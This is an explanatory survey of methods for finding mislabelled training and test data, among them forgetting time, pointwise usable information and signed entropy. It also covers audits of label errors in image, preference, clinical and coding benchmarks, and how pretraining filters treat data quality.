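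Suppose the first half contains a cat labelled "dog". The second half has hundreds of similar cats, nearly all labelled "cat", and training on them soon changes the model's prediction for the mislabelled cat. Almost nothing in the second half resembles the unusual seven, so the new training does little to change the prediction for it. The model should therefore forget the mislabelled cat quickly and the seven slowly, if at all.

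Maini and colleagues proved this for a simplified linear model, assuming that the second half contains no rare or mislabelled examples. With unlimited training, the model forgets the rare examples too, so the method depends on the model forgetting the mislabelled ones sooner.

One experiment tested rarity with CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 groups of five. It used the groups as labels and gave the five classes in each group 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 images. Learning time depended strongly on how rare an image's class was, but forgetting time hardly did. Another experiment combined MNIST digits with CIFAR-10 photographs and gave 10% of the examples wrong labels. The model learned many correctly labelled photographs as slowly as the mislabelled examples, but forgetting time clearly separated those photographs from the mislabelled examples.

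The table gives the AUCs of several measures for detecting errors planted in 10% of the labels. Learning time is the epoch after which the model always predicts the recorded label. Correctness and confidence are the data-map measures, calculated from training on the first half.

| Dataset | Learning time | Correctness | Confidence | Forgetting time | Learning and forgetting time combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
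| Imagenette | 0.834 | 0.912 | 0.786 | 0.931 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.740 | 0.900 | 0.947 | 0.938 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.700 | 0.899 | 0.860 | 0.865 | 0.926 |
| MNIST | 0.973 | 0.998 | 0.965 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| EMNIST | 0.987 | 0.990 | 0.984 | 0.987 | 0.997 |

Forgetting time was far better than learning time on the three photographic datasets. Among the data map measures, confidence did slightly better than forgetting time on CIFAR-10, and correctness did better on CIFAR-100. Combining forgetting time with learning time gave the best or joint best result on every dataset, which suggests that the two carry different information. All the planted errors were uniform, the easiest kind to find.

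The method also worked on text. Maini and colleagues list ten film-review sentences that a language model forgot within three epochs, and all ten had wrong labels. For example, "Lacks depth" was labelled positive.

Models also forget some correctly labelled examples quickly. When the researchers trained a model to distinguish horses from aeroplanes, it soon forgot aeroplanes on green backgrounds and horses on blue ones. The model had evidently relied on the background, and the second half of the data contained many green pictures labelled "horse". A model can therefore quickly forget an atypical example that resembles a common example of another class.

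The distinction matters when removing examples from a dataset. In CIFAR-10 with no planted errors, removing the images that the model learned last lowered test accuracy more than removing random images did, while removing the images that it forgot first lowered it less.

Forgetting time is fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.81 between runs with different random seeds, compared with 0.52 for learning time. But forgetting time depends on the learning rate in the second stage. A large model can learn the second half without forgetting anything if the rate is very low, and it forgets almost everything if the rate is very high. Each run also scores only half of the dataset, so developers have to swap the halves and repeat both stages to score the rest.

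### Pointwise usable information

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, measure how much an input helps a given model to predict its label. They fine-tune the model twice, once normally and once with every input replaced by an empty string. The second version can learn only how common each label is. The pointwise usable information (PVI) of a held-out example is:

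PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′(y | x) − log₂ g(y | empty)

Here x is the input, y is the recorded label, g′ is the normal model's probability for y, and g is the probability from the model without inputs. With three equally common labels, g is about 1/3. A recorded label with g′ = 0.9 then has a PVI of log₂(0.9 × 3) ≈ 1.4 bits, and one with g′ = 0.01 has a PVI of about −5.1 bits. A negative value means the normal model gave the recorded label a lower probability than the model without inputs did.

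If all labels are equally common, the second term is the same for every example. PVI then ranks examples by the probability of the recorded label, so it is closely related to confidence on a data map. The main difference is that PVI uses one out-of-sample prediction, while a data map averages predictions over training. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared the two on SNLI and found that PVI closely followed confidence. Average PVI was lowest in the hard-to-learn region, higher in the ambiguous region and highest in the easy-to-learn region.

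PVI therefore has the same difficulty with hard examples. One of the ten lowest values in the SNLI test set, −7.9, belongs to a pair made up of a description of a woman laughing and the statement that she is not laughing. The statement is wrongly labelled as following from the description. Another pair describes women enjoying table tennis and states that they are playing ping pong. This statement is correctly labelled as following from the description, yet the pair's PVI is even lower, at −8.7.

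Ethayarajh and colleagues found that when one sentence follows from another, the pair is hardest for the model if the two sentences have no words in common. The model seems to use shared words as a shortcut, which may explain the low score of the table-tennis pair, whose sentences share little besides "women". A low score can thus reflect a weakness of the model, and deleting such pairs would make the shortcut more reliable in the remaining data.

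PVI was also lower on average when fewer annotators agreed with the recorded label. A single low value could therefore mean a wrong label, a hard example or a question with more than one reasonable answer.

### Entropy with and without the recorded label

Some detectors use only the model's uncertainty, usually measured by entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each class and the sum is over all classes. Entropy is 0 when the model gives one class a probability of 1, and highest when all classes are equally likely. In *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), entropy fell steadily during training for most correctly labelled medical images and stayed high for most mislabelled ones. But it also stayed high for some difficult images with correct labels. For example, a harmless mole labelled as a melanoma and a difficult but correctly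 labelled mole had almost identical entropy curves.

Entropy does not depend on the recorded label, so Li, Zheng and colleagues give it a sign, which is positive in epochs when the model's most probable class matches the recorded label and negative otherwise. They then add up the signed values over all epochs. Suppose two images both have entropies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 in four epochs, so that entropy alone cannot separate them. If the model never predicts the first image's label, that image's total is −3.2. If it predicts the second image's label in every epoch except the first, that image's total is −0.9 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4.

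The table gives F1 scores in per cent for three medical datasets with planted errors that imitate the mistakes of a trained classifier. ISIC contains images of skin lesions, DeepDRiD photographs of the retina, and PANDA images of prostate tissue. The second column is the score from flagging every image, which depends only on the noise rate.

| Dataset and noise rate | Flagging everything | Entropy | AUM | Signed entropy |
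|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC, 10% | 18.2 | 35.3 | 43.0 | 47.8 |
| ISIC, 50% | 66.7 | 63.7 | 71.4 | 79.9 |
| DeepDRiD, 10% | 18.2 | 42.9 | 41.4 | 46.6 |
| DeepDRiD, 50% | 66.7 | 61.1 | 61.8 | 73.0 |
| PANDA, 10% | 18.2 | 51.8 | 61.3 | 73.2 |
| PANDA, 50% | 66.7 | 65.9 | 76.5 | 81.9 |

On all three datasets, at a noise rate of 50%, entropy alone did worse than flagging every example. Adding the sign raised F1 by 4 to 21 points in the six cases shown. The gain over AUM, which also uses the recorded label, was usually smaller. Much of the improvement over plain entropy therefore probably comes simply from using the recorded label, as data maps also do.

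Signed entropy also did best on real errors. On chest X-rays with labels extracted from doctors' reports, it scored 83.6%, compared with 80.3% for AUM. On CIFAR-100N, it scored 81.4%, and the next best method, SimiFeat, scored 79.2%.

However, F1 does not show how many of the false alarms were hard, correctly labelled images. The sign helps only if the model eventually predicts the right label, so images of a rare disease that it never learns to recognise would still get a negative total. The signed entropy is also close to zero when the model confidently predicts a class other than the recorded one. Probabilities of 0.01 for the recorded label and 0.99 for another class give only −0.06, compared with −0.67 for 0.4 and 0.6. A label can therefore rank as less suspicious when the model confidently predicts another class from the start than when its predictions are uncertain.

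Changing how the model trains may also help. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) deliberately mislabelled 10% of CIFAR-100 and found a moderate overlap between the AUM values of clean and mislabelled images under the usual loss. The overlap was much smaller with piecewise-zero loss.

### When more than one label is right

All these methods assume that each example has one correct label. Li, Zheng and colleagues exclude disagreement between annotators from their work, though they note that even experienced dermatologists may disagree about a lesion without a tissue test. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) traces the term "human label variation" to a 2022 paper by Plank, who used it for plausible and meaningful differences between annotators.

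Single-label error detectors can flag valid labels when an item has more than one. In *VariErr NLI*, annotators reviewed the reasons for their own labels, which left 749 valid labels for 500 items, at least 249 more than one per item. A perfect single-label detector that kept one valid label per item and flagged the rest would flag about 378 labels. Only the 129 that failed the review, roughly a third, would be errors. The share of errors among flagged labels would be higher in most datasets, because these items came from a pool with low agreement. *EVADE* (2025) points out that a major survey of error detectors covered only single-label tasks.

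If the labels form a scale, the size of a disagreement can help tell a wrong label from a hard example. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) distinguishes adjacent errors, where the label is one step from the true one, from distant errors. Adjacent errors usually reflect minor disagreement about a boundary, so a reviewer with limited time could check the distant ones first. Chew and colleagues also offer a statistical test of whether one shared truth or a separate truth for each annotator fits a task better. Both approaches need more information than many datasets store. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, major public collections of human preferences have only one annotator per example or merge several answers into one.

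In Arabic dialect identification, researchers have checked the results of training dynamics with native speakers. Datasets for this task label each tweet with the country its author posted from, but many sentences are natural in several countries. In *Curriculum Learning and Pseudo-Labeling Improve the Generalization of Multi-Label Arabic Dialect Identification*, Mekky, El Zeftawy and colleagues (2026) trained 18 classifiers, each to judge whether a tweet would be acceptable in one country's dialects. They used tweets from that country and standard Arabic tweets from anywhere as positive examples, and all other tweets as negative examples, although many of those might also be acceptable in that country.

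They calculated each example's correctness from about five checks per epoch, ignoring the first epoch. One speaker from each of six countries then judged up to ten tweets from each range of correctness. The table shows the totals across all six speakers.

| Correctness | Negative examples judged acceptable | Positive examples judged acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 of 39 (95%) | 18 of 58 (31%) |
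| Above 0, below 0.2 | 33 of 35 (94%) | 23 of 52 (44%) |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 54 of 57 (95%) | 25 of 60 (42%) |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 51 of 60 (85%) | 29 of 60 (48%) |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 46 of 60 (77%) | 38 of 60 (63%) |
| 0.8 to below 1 | 40 of 60 (67%) | 44 of 60 (73%) |
| 1 | 12 of 60 (20%) | 52 of 60 (87%) |

A negative label was wrong if a speaker found the tweet acceptable. Of the negative labels with a correctness below 0.4, about 95% were wrong. Low correctness was a less reliable sign of a wrong positive label. Even at a correctness of 0, speakers accepted 31% of the tweets labelled positive, so that 31% were hard examples with correct labels. Mekky and colleagues suggest that the large excess of negative examples lowered the scores of the positive ones. They conclude that people still have to check the flagged examples.

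The flags also miss many wrong labels. For Egypt, 3,046 negative examples, or 7.2% of the total, had a correctness below 1. If 20% of the remaining 39,000 or so were also acceptable, as in the combined sample, about 7,900 wrong labels would go unflagged, and recall would be below 30%. This estimate is rough because the 20% comes from only 60 tweets.

Changing the label on these tweets to another country would not correct them, because the original country may also be right. The remedy is to allow several labels per tweet, but this is expensive. Mekky and colleagues cite a cost of up to $1,700 for having speakers from nine countries label 1,120 sentences.

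### What removing hard examples can cost

Liao and Melero (2026), in *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task*, tested how useful hard examples are in translation with a glossary. For example, a Spanish glossary for programmers may require the English term "pull request" where a general translation model would write "solicitud de extracción". The model has to learn to follow the glossary even when it would normally choose another term.

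The researchers had an earlier version of their model translate each training sentence without a glossary. They classed an example as easy if the translation already contained every required term, and as hard otherwise. They then trained the same seven-billion-parameter model on six mixtures, each containing about 76,000 glossary examples, mostly medical, and the same 682,431 examples of other tasks. The mixtures differed only in the share of glossary examples that were hard. The test covered translation from English into German, Spanish and Russian, with 1,589 required terms.

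| Share of hard examples | Required terms translated correctly |
|---|---|
| 0% | 78.7% |
| 25% | 86.7% |
| 50% | 86.3% |
| About 52% (random selection) | 88.5% |
| 75% | 89.2% |
| 100% | 89.9% |

Training only on hard examples was 11.2 percentage points better than training only on easy ones (95% interval 9.5 to 12.8). General translation quality was about the same. The gain was largest for Russian, at 15.7 points, although none of the glossary examples were in Russian.

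For someone cleaning a dataset, the comparison with random selection is more relevant. A filter that removed every hard example as an error would have reduced accuracy from 88.5% to 78.7%. Choosing only hard examples raised accuracy by 1.4 points over random selection, but this gain is uncertain because the random mixture and the 50% mixture differed by 2.2 points despite having almost the same share of hard examples.

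The hard examples were useful partly because Liao and Melero had already checked them. Both groups had passed the same filters, which required every glossary term to appear in its sentence and the two sentences to have similar embeddings. In unchecked web text, many examples where the model disagrees with the recorded translation would be misaligned pairs, and training only on those examples could teach the model their errors.

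## How many labels are wrong in the data used to test and align language models?

When a label in a test set is wrong, a model that gives the right answer loses a point. Language model developers also rely on preference data, which are pairs of chatbot answers in which someone has marked the better one. They use these pairs to align models (train them to behave as people want) and to test reward models, which score answers during that training. If the mark is on the worse answer, the training favours worse behaviour.

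### Ten standard test sets

The best-known count of such errors predates the era of chatbots. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. They flagged labels that might be wrong using confident learning, which compares recorded labels with a model's out-of-sample predictions. Five online workers then reviewed each flagged example, choosing the recorded label, the model's alternative, both or neither. The recorded label counted as an error unless at least three of the five chose only that label. For QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews, the workers checked only a sample of the flagged examples.

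| Test set | Examples | Suspects confirmed | Labels wrong, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 10,000 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 10,000 | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 10,000 | 26% | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 (images) | 29,780 | 19% | 1.54% |
| ImageNet, validation set (images) | 50,000 | 54% | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 50,426,266 | 75% | 10.12% |
| 20news (newsgroup posts) | 7,532 | 88% | 1.09% |
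| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | 9,996,437 | 73% | 3.90% |
| AudioSet (sounds) | 20,371 | 90% | 1.35% |

On average, workers confirmed errors in 51% of the labels that confident learning flagged, and at least 3.3% of all labels were wrong. The overall rate is a minimum because the workers checked only the flagged examples.

For ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues also estimated how many errors they had missed. Experts reviewed up to one flagged and one unflagged image from each of the 1,000 classes, spending about a minute on each image. They found errors in 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. Unflagged images made up 89% of all images, so their errors add about 14 percentage points (0.89 × 16%) to the original 6%. This brings the total to around 20%, of which confident learning had found less than a third.

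This total depends heavily on what counts as an error. In more than half of the faulty unflagged images, both labels applied, so the recorded label was correct but incomplete. If these don't count as errors, about 9% of the labels are wrong, based on the experts' figures. For the more recent *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues trained seven annotators to relabel all 50,000 images. They found a similar share of wrong labels, about 12%. A third of the images showed objects from several classes, and 3.8% showed none of the 1,000 classes.

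Careful relabelling can still give different error rates. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared these annotations with an earlier relabelling of the same images. One set puts the share of original labels that are wrong at 11.1%, and the other puts it at 15.7%. They agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images.

### When errors change the ranking of models

Northcutt and colleagues tested 34 image classifiers on ImageNet and found that removing the label errors hardly changed their ranking. But when they scored the classifiers only on the mislabelled images, correcting the labels changed the ranking drastically. NASNet, a large model, fell from first to 29th, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first.

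The overall ranking held because there were few such images. If a share N of the test set had a wrong label that people could correct, a model's accuracy on the corrected test set is:

accuracy = (1 − N) × accuracy on the other images + N × accuracy on the corrected images

Suppose a large model scores 80% on the other images and 30% on the corrected ones, while a small model scores 76% and 60%. If corrected images make up 3% of the test set, the large model leads by 78.5% to 75.5%. If they make up 15%, the small model leads by 73.6% to 72.5%. In ImageNet the share was 2.9%, and ResNet-18 would have overtaken the larger ResNet-50 at about 9%. The expert review suggests that the true share is around 5%, so ResNet-50 probably still ranks higher on ImageNet but might not on a noisier dataset.

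Large models may do worse on these images because they learn the annotators' systematic mistakes more thoroughly, or because developers chose the designs of newer models by their scores on the faulty test set. The way the researchers found the errors may also exaggerate the reversal. Confident learning used predictions from a ResNet-50 model, and workers could correct a label only to the alternative based on those predictions. The corrected images are therefore ones that a ResNet-50 tends to get right, which could favour similar models.

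### Finding wrong answers from the responses of 114 models

Test sets for language models are harder to check, because judging an answer may require expert knowledge or a long calculation. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for wrong reference answers by comparing the responses of 114 models, released between 2023 and 2026, to 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks contain preference data, and three contain multiple-choice questions in mathematics and science.

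Item response theory is a statistical method that researchers developed to measure human ability from test results. It describes each question by a curve that gives the chance of a correct response at each level of ability. Here "correct" means that the response matches the reference answer, even if the reference is wrong. The four-parameter version is:

P(correct) = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) rises from 0 to 1. The model's ability is θ, the question's difficulty is b, and a measures how sharply the question separates weak from strong models. The floor c is the chance that a very weak model matches the reference, and the ceiling d is the chance that a very strong one does.

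For a sound question, d should be close to 1, however difficult the question is. If the reference is wrong, stronger models should become less likely to choose it. Land and Bikel therefore fit the curve to each question twice, once with d fixed at 1, so that it rises with ability, and once with d fixed at 0, so that it falls. The suspicion score is the difference in fit:

Δℓ = average log-likelihood with d = 0 − average log-likelihood with d = 1

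For example, if a question has two options and c = 0.5, a = 2 and b = 0, the rising curve gives a weak model (θ = −1) a 56% chance of matching the reference and a strong model (θ = 1) a 94% chance. The falling curve gives them chances of 44% and 6%. If only the weak model matches the reference, the average log-likelihood is −0.44 for the falling curve and −1.70 for the rising one, so the score is 1.26. Any positive score suggests a wrong reference. Real scores are usually smaller, because the procedure adjusts a, b and c separately for each curve.

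Land and Bikel dropped questions with tied or unanimous responses and scored the remaining 19,164, of which 874 had a positive score. Among the 200 highest-ranked, 95% had a wrong reference answer, leaving aside those with more than one defensible answer. The figure was 91.5% for a much simpler ranking, by how many of the ten strongest models rejected the reference answer.

Of all 874 flagged questions, 81% had a wrong reference answer or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. These figures imply that 6–7% of the questions were faulty and that the method found a little over half of the faulty ones. The method flagged less than 1% of the multiple-choice questions based on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH, but 32% of the hardest chat questions in RM-Bench, a test for reward models.

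The errors had three main sources. The most common was choosing the reference answer by a mechanical rule. For example, RM-Bench pairs a very short answer with a detailed one that contains a planted mistake, and always marks the short one as better. Sometimes the short answer leaves out so much that the detailed one is still more useful. Other errors were in answers that benchmark makers had copied from older datasets without checking. In the remaining cases, the question had no single best answer, for example because two options were the same.

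The 95% figure mostly measures agreement with another language model, GPT-5.4, which Land and Bikel used to judge which references were wrong. They gave it other models' arguments for each reference and for the leading alternative. For GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they instead assumed that all the experts' answers were right. They reviewed the top flagged questions by hand and found that GPT-5.4 detected many errors but sometimes marked the reference as correct when both answers were acceptable. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models, though leaving it out hardly changed the ranking.

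On the flagged preference questions, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B chose the reference answer 78% of the time, compared with 38% for other reward models. Its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks, or it may have learned these labels from training data that overlapped with them. Its high score on RewardBench 2 may therefore come partly from agreeing with wrong labels.

### Preference data for alignment

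HH-RLHF is a public dataset from Anthropic with 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs. People chose the more helpful or less harmful answer in each pair. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (July 2026), Song, Watson and colleagues searched the dataset for choices that conflict with those in similar conversations.

For each pair, they found the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts. They then measured how seeing one of these neighbours, along with its recorded choice, changed a language model's prediction:

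shift = ln P(recorded choice, after seeing the neighbour) − ln P(recorded choice)

If the probability falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the shift is ln(0.2/0.6) = −1.1. The researchers averaged the shifts over the 15 neighbours, compared the result with the averages of nearby pairs, and flagged extreme values in both directions. A very low value means that similar conversations contradict the recorded choice. A very high value usually means that the model initially gave the choice a very low probability, which the neighbours raised slightly.

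Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each flagged pair with the neighbour that had lowered its probability most, and judged whether either had the wrong answer marked. It confirmed 191 errors among the 450 flagged test pairs and their neighbours. It judged 31.5% of the flagged pairs to be mislabelled, compared with 18.4% of randomly chosen pairs. The method therefore finds errors more efficiently than random checking, but most of the pairs it flags are correctly labelled, and it would miss most of the errors if Gemini's verdicts on the random pairs are right.

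Those verdicts are uncertain. Song and colleagues gave the same cases to two more judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8. At least two of the three judges confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed 38. The judges differed mainly in how strict they were. If requiring all three to agree removed the same share of errors from the random pairs, the estimated noise rate would fall from about 18% to about 4%.

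Other estimates differ even more. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) lists noise rates of 39% for HH-RLHF, 48% for SHP, 3.6% for HelpSteer and 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF. It is hard to believe that nearly half of the choices in a usable dataset are mistakes. Song and colleagues asked three current models which answer was better, and the models' choices differed from those recorded in HH-RLHF about 37% of the time, so the 39% may largely reflect differences in taste.

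To test whether repairing the training data helped, Song and colleagues reversed 2,890 choices and deleted 974 pairs in which both answers were faulty. They then trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model, to favour the chosen answers. Its accuracy on the original test set was 69.0%, compared with 68.5% after training on the unrepaired data. Correcting the test set instead raised the accuracy of the model trained on unrepaired data slightly more, from 68.5% to 69.2%.

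Accuracy rose from 69.0% to 70.4% on the 142 test pairs whose recorded choice Gemini had reversed, a gain of two pairs. Deleting all the flagged training pairs without consulting a judge gained five pairs. These results come from one training run for each version. In a follow-up with five runs each, starting from a partly trained model, every run on repaired data scored higher on these pairs than every run on unrepaired data.

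### A clinical benchmark built with language models

MedCalc-Bench tests whether a model can read a patient's notes and calculate a medical score, such as one for the risk of bleeding. Its makers used GPT-3.5 to match notes with suitable scores and GPT-4 to extract the patient's details, then computed the answers with scripts.

Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro check each of the benchmark's 1,047 test answers five times, with access to web search. They flagged the 279 answers (26.6%) in which at least four checks found a clinically significant error. In one case, GPT-4 had apparently confused albumin with haemoglobin and extracted a physically impossible value. In another, a script counted part of a coma score twice. Some questions had no valid answer, such as one that asked for a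 correction for high blood sugar in a patient whose blood sugar was low.

Gemini then calculated the scores from the notes, without seeing the original answers. It gave consistent results for 887 items. Of these, 220 differed from the original by more than 5%, and Gemini judged another 66 impossible to calculate. Together, these 286 items make up 27.3% of the test set. This is close to the 26.6% figure, but the same model produced both and could have misread the same scoring rule each time, so the match is weaker evidence than it appears.

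Physicians checked only a small part of this work. One physician reviewed seven flagged answers in his own specialty and agreed that all seven were wrong. With so few cases, the true share of flagged answers that are wrong could be as low as 59%. Three physicians then calculated the scores for the 50 items where the old and new answers differed most, with one physician per item. Their scores matched the new answers on 37 items (74%) and the original answers on 10 (20%). The original answers to these items were very unreliable, but Gemini's replacements were also wrong about a quarter of the time. These rates don't apply to the whole benchmark, because the researchers chose extreme cases.

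The errors affected both testing and training. Four leading models scored 63–69% against the original answers and 16–23 points higher against the corrected ones. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of an eight-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, rewarding the first for matching the original answers and the second for matching Gemini's. On the 50 items with physicians' answers, the first copy averaged 38.4% late in training and the second 51.9%. Scoring against physicians' answers is more convincing than scoring against Gemini's, though 50 items is a small test.

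### Tests that reject correct programs

Coding benchmarks use automated tests in place of labels. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source software, and a model's fix counts as correct only if it passes every test. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024, after three software engineers independently reviewed each problem. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the problems contained errors.

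OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a far more thorough check from February 2026. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one test imported a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentions, so a working solution that used another name would fail. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. In one case, the tests covered three bugs but the description covered only one.

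OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 faulty problems, so at least 16% of the 500 are faulty. The other 362 could also have faults, including tests so weak that they accept bad solutions.

Selecting problems that models fail tends to concentrate label errors, as Guo showed with ImageNet. When 66 classifiers all failed to predict an image's recorded label, the label was wrong 61% of the time, compared with 11.1% overall. These images were 3.8% of the total but included about 21% of the mislabelled images (0.61 × 3.8 / 11.1) and less than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Developers who make a benchmark harder by keeping only the questions that current models fail will therefore collect wrong answers along with hard questions. For example, *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports that in a second review of Humanity's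 Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, the items with problems had invalid or uncertain answers and explanations more often than invalid or uncertain questions.

Faulty tests can also reward memorisation. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. The tests for one problem required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorised the parameter from the software's release notes. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

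### Models judging the labels that judge models

Language models made most of the decisions in the audits of question answers, preferences and clinical scores. Developers then use the corrected labels to test and train other language models. If models make the same mistake, their agreement can make a correct label look wrong, and changing that label would reward models for the mistake.

GPQA Diamond may contain such cases. Land and Bikel's method flagged six of the benchmark's 165 questions, which they treat as false alarms because experts wrote the questions and other experts checked them. Weak models apparently guessed, while strong models converged on the same tempting wrong option. A wrong reference answer produces the same pattern, so testing more models of the same kind would not show which explanation is correct.

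Models can also miss errors that people find. In a sample Guo examined from ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to be difficult for classifiers, a human annotator judged 10% of the labels wrong (95% interval 5–16%), while two vision-language models found only 4%. Volkov and colleagues describe a test on difficult images where GPT-4o disagreed with their trained annotators. The annotators accepted or incorporated the model's answer in about half of the cases, so its objections were useful but too unreliable to apply automatically.

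The choice of what to check can introduce another bias. For *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, the developers audited 15 sets of benchmark questions. They used three model judges to look for faults in the questions that at least one of the strongest existing models had answered wrongly. They removed 3,634 of 69,168 questions (5.3%), with rates from 0.6% to 18.2% across the sets. This procedure cannot find a wrong reference answer that all the strongest models repeat. It also tends to raise those models' scores, because at least one of them had failed each removed question.

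Some faults can be proved without relying on a model's judgment. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, traced answers back to written rules and ran the benchmarks' own programs. In a tax benchmark, the form requires entering zero if a subtraction gives a negative number, but the program that produced the reference answers kept the negative number. Fixing this step changed 27 of 300 references. In another benchmark, the scoring program deleted decimal points, so it converted $259,487.13 to 25,948,713 and rejected it. Correcting the program raised the share of accepted answers by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models, without changing any answer or reference.

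Where no such proof exists, the benchmark's makers or independent experts can review what a model finds. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to compare the instructions, reference solutions and scoring programs of scientific coding tasks. This identified 12 faults in ScienceAgentBench that the benchmark's makers then confirmed. In one task, the instruction called for chemical formulas in a standard notation, but the scoring program checked for drug names. On 50 tasks from another benchmark, five models together found 20 of the 24 faults that experts had corrected independently. That audit cost less than $15, but nobody established how many of the models' additional findings were real.

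## Does removing faulty data produce better models?

Deleting the labels that the label-swap audit flagged raised test accuracy in every noisy image setting. In those experiments, the researchers knew which labels were wrong. Pretraining text has no such labels to check, so developers usually judge a filter by training small models with and without it and comparing their benchmark scores. By this measure, a document is good if training on similar documents raises the scores.

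### How a training trial works

In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) tested each version of FineWeb, the English predecessor of FineWeb2, by training two models with 1.71 billion parameters on it and averaging their scores. The two models learned from different random samples and began with different starting values, which reduced the role of luck. Everything except the data stayed the same between versions. Most tests of filters used 28 billion tokens per model, and the larger checks used 350 billion. In total, the team trained over 70 models, which took about 80,000 hours on high-end chips.

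They scored the models on eight benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), ARC (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of an everyday scene). They chose tests on which small models score above chance, improve steadily during training, and get similar results when trained on different samples of the same data. These requirements are sensible, but they rule out any skill that a small model cannot yet show.

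### What each filter treats as quality

Heuristic rules treat quality as normal form. To find useful rules, Penedo and colleagues computed more than 50 statistics for a better and a worse version of the same crawl, and looked for values that were more common in the worse one. This gave 16 candidate rules, which they tested in training trials. They kept three, which remove a document if:

- at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation,
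- at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines, or
- at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters.

Together the three rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%. A stricter rule from C4, which deletes every line without final punctuation, raised the HellaSwag score more than any other single C4 rule but removed about 30% of the tokens. C4's other rules together did better and removed only about 7%.

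Perplexity filters treat quality as predictability. A reference model, often trained on Wikipedia, reads each document and assigns a probability to every token. For a document of n tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p(token))

A document's perplexity is 4 if every token has a probability of 0.25, and 100 if every token has a probability of 0.01. Curators keep documents with low perplexity. This removes garbled text, but it can also let repetitive spam through and, like rules tuned on Wikipedia, reject good text that doesn't read like an encyclopedia.

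Classifiers measure quality by resemblance to text that someone has chosen as good. They usually learn to distinguish a small set of such text from random web pages, then score every page in the crawl. For FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues used grades instead. They had Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a much smaller model to predict the grades. Keeping only pages that the smaller model scored at least 3 reduced FineWeb from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. The smaller model's F1 at that cut-off was 82%, measured against Llama's grades, not human ones. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes repeating this method with a different model as the grader.

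### The comparisons of 2024

In a trial with 350 billion tokens, training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised the model's score from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on ARC. The filter used to create FineWeb-Edu had removed more than 90% of FineWeb's text, but enough remained for the trial.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, compared types of filter directly. They created a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and fixed the training procedure for each model size, so that only the data could differ. Their main score averages 22 tasks after rescaling each so that 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect:

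rescaled score = 100 × (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

An accuracy of 40% on a question with four options becomes a score of 20. The table shows scores for models with 1.4 billion parameters, each trained on 28.8 billion tokens.

| Filter added to the basic rules | What it keeps | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everything that passes the rules | 27.5 |
| PageRank | Pages that other pages are likely to link to | 26.1 |
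| SemDedup | Documents whose content is not too similar to others' | 27.1 |
| Embedding classifier | Documents whose embeddings resemble those of the "good" set | 27.2 |
| AskLLM | Documents that a language model judges helpful | 28.6 |
| Perplexity | Documents that a reference model finds predictable | 29.0 |
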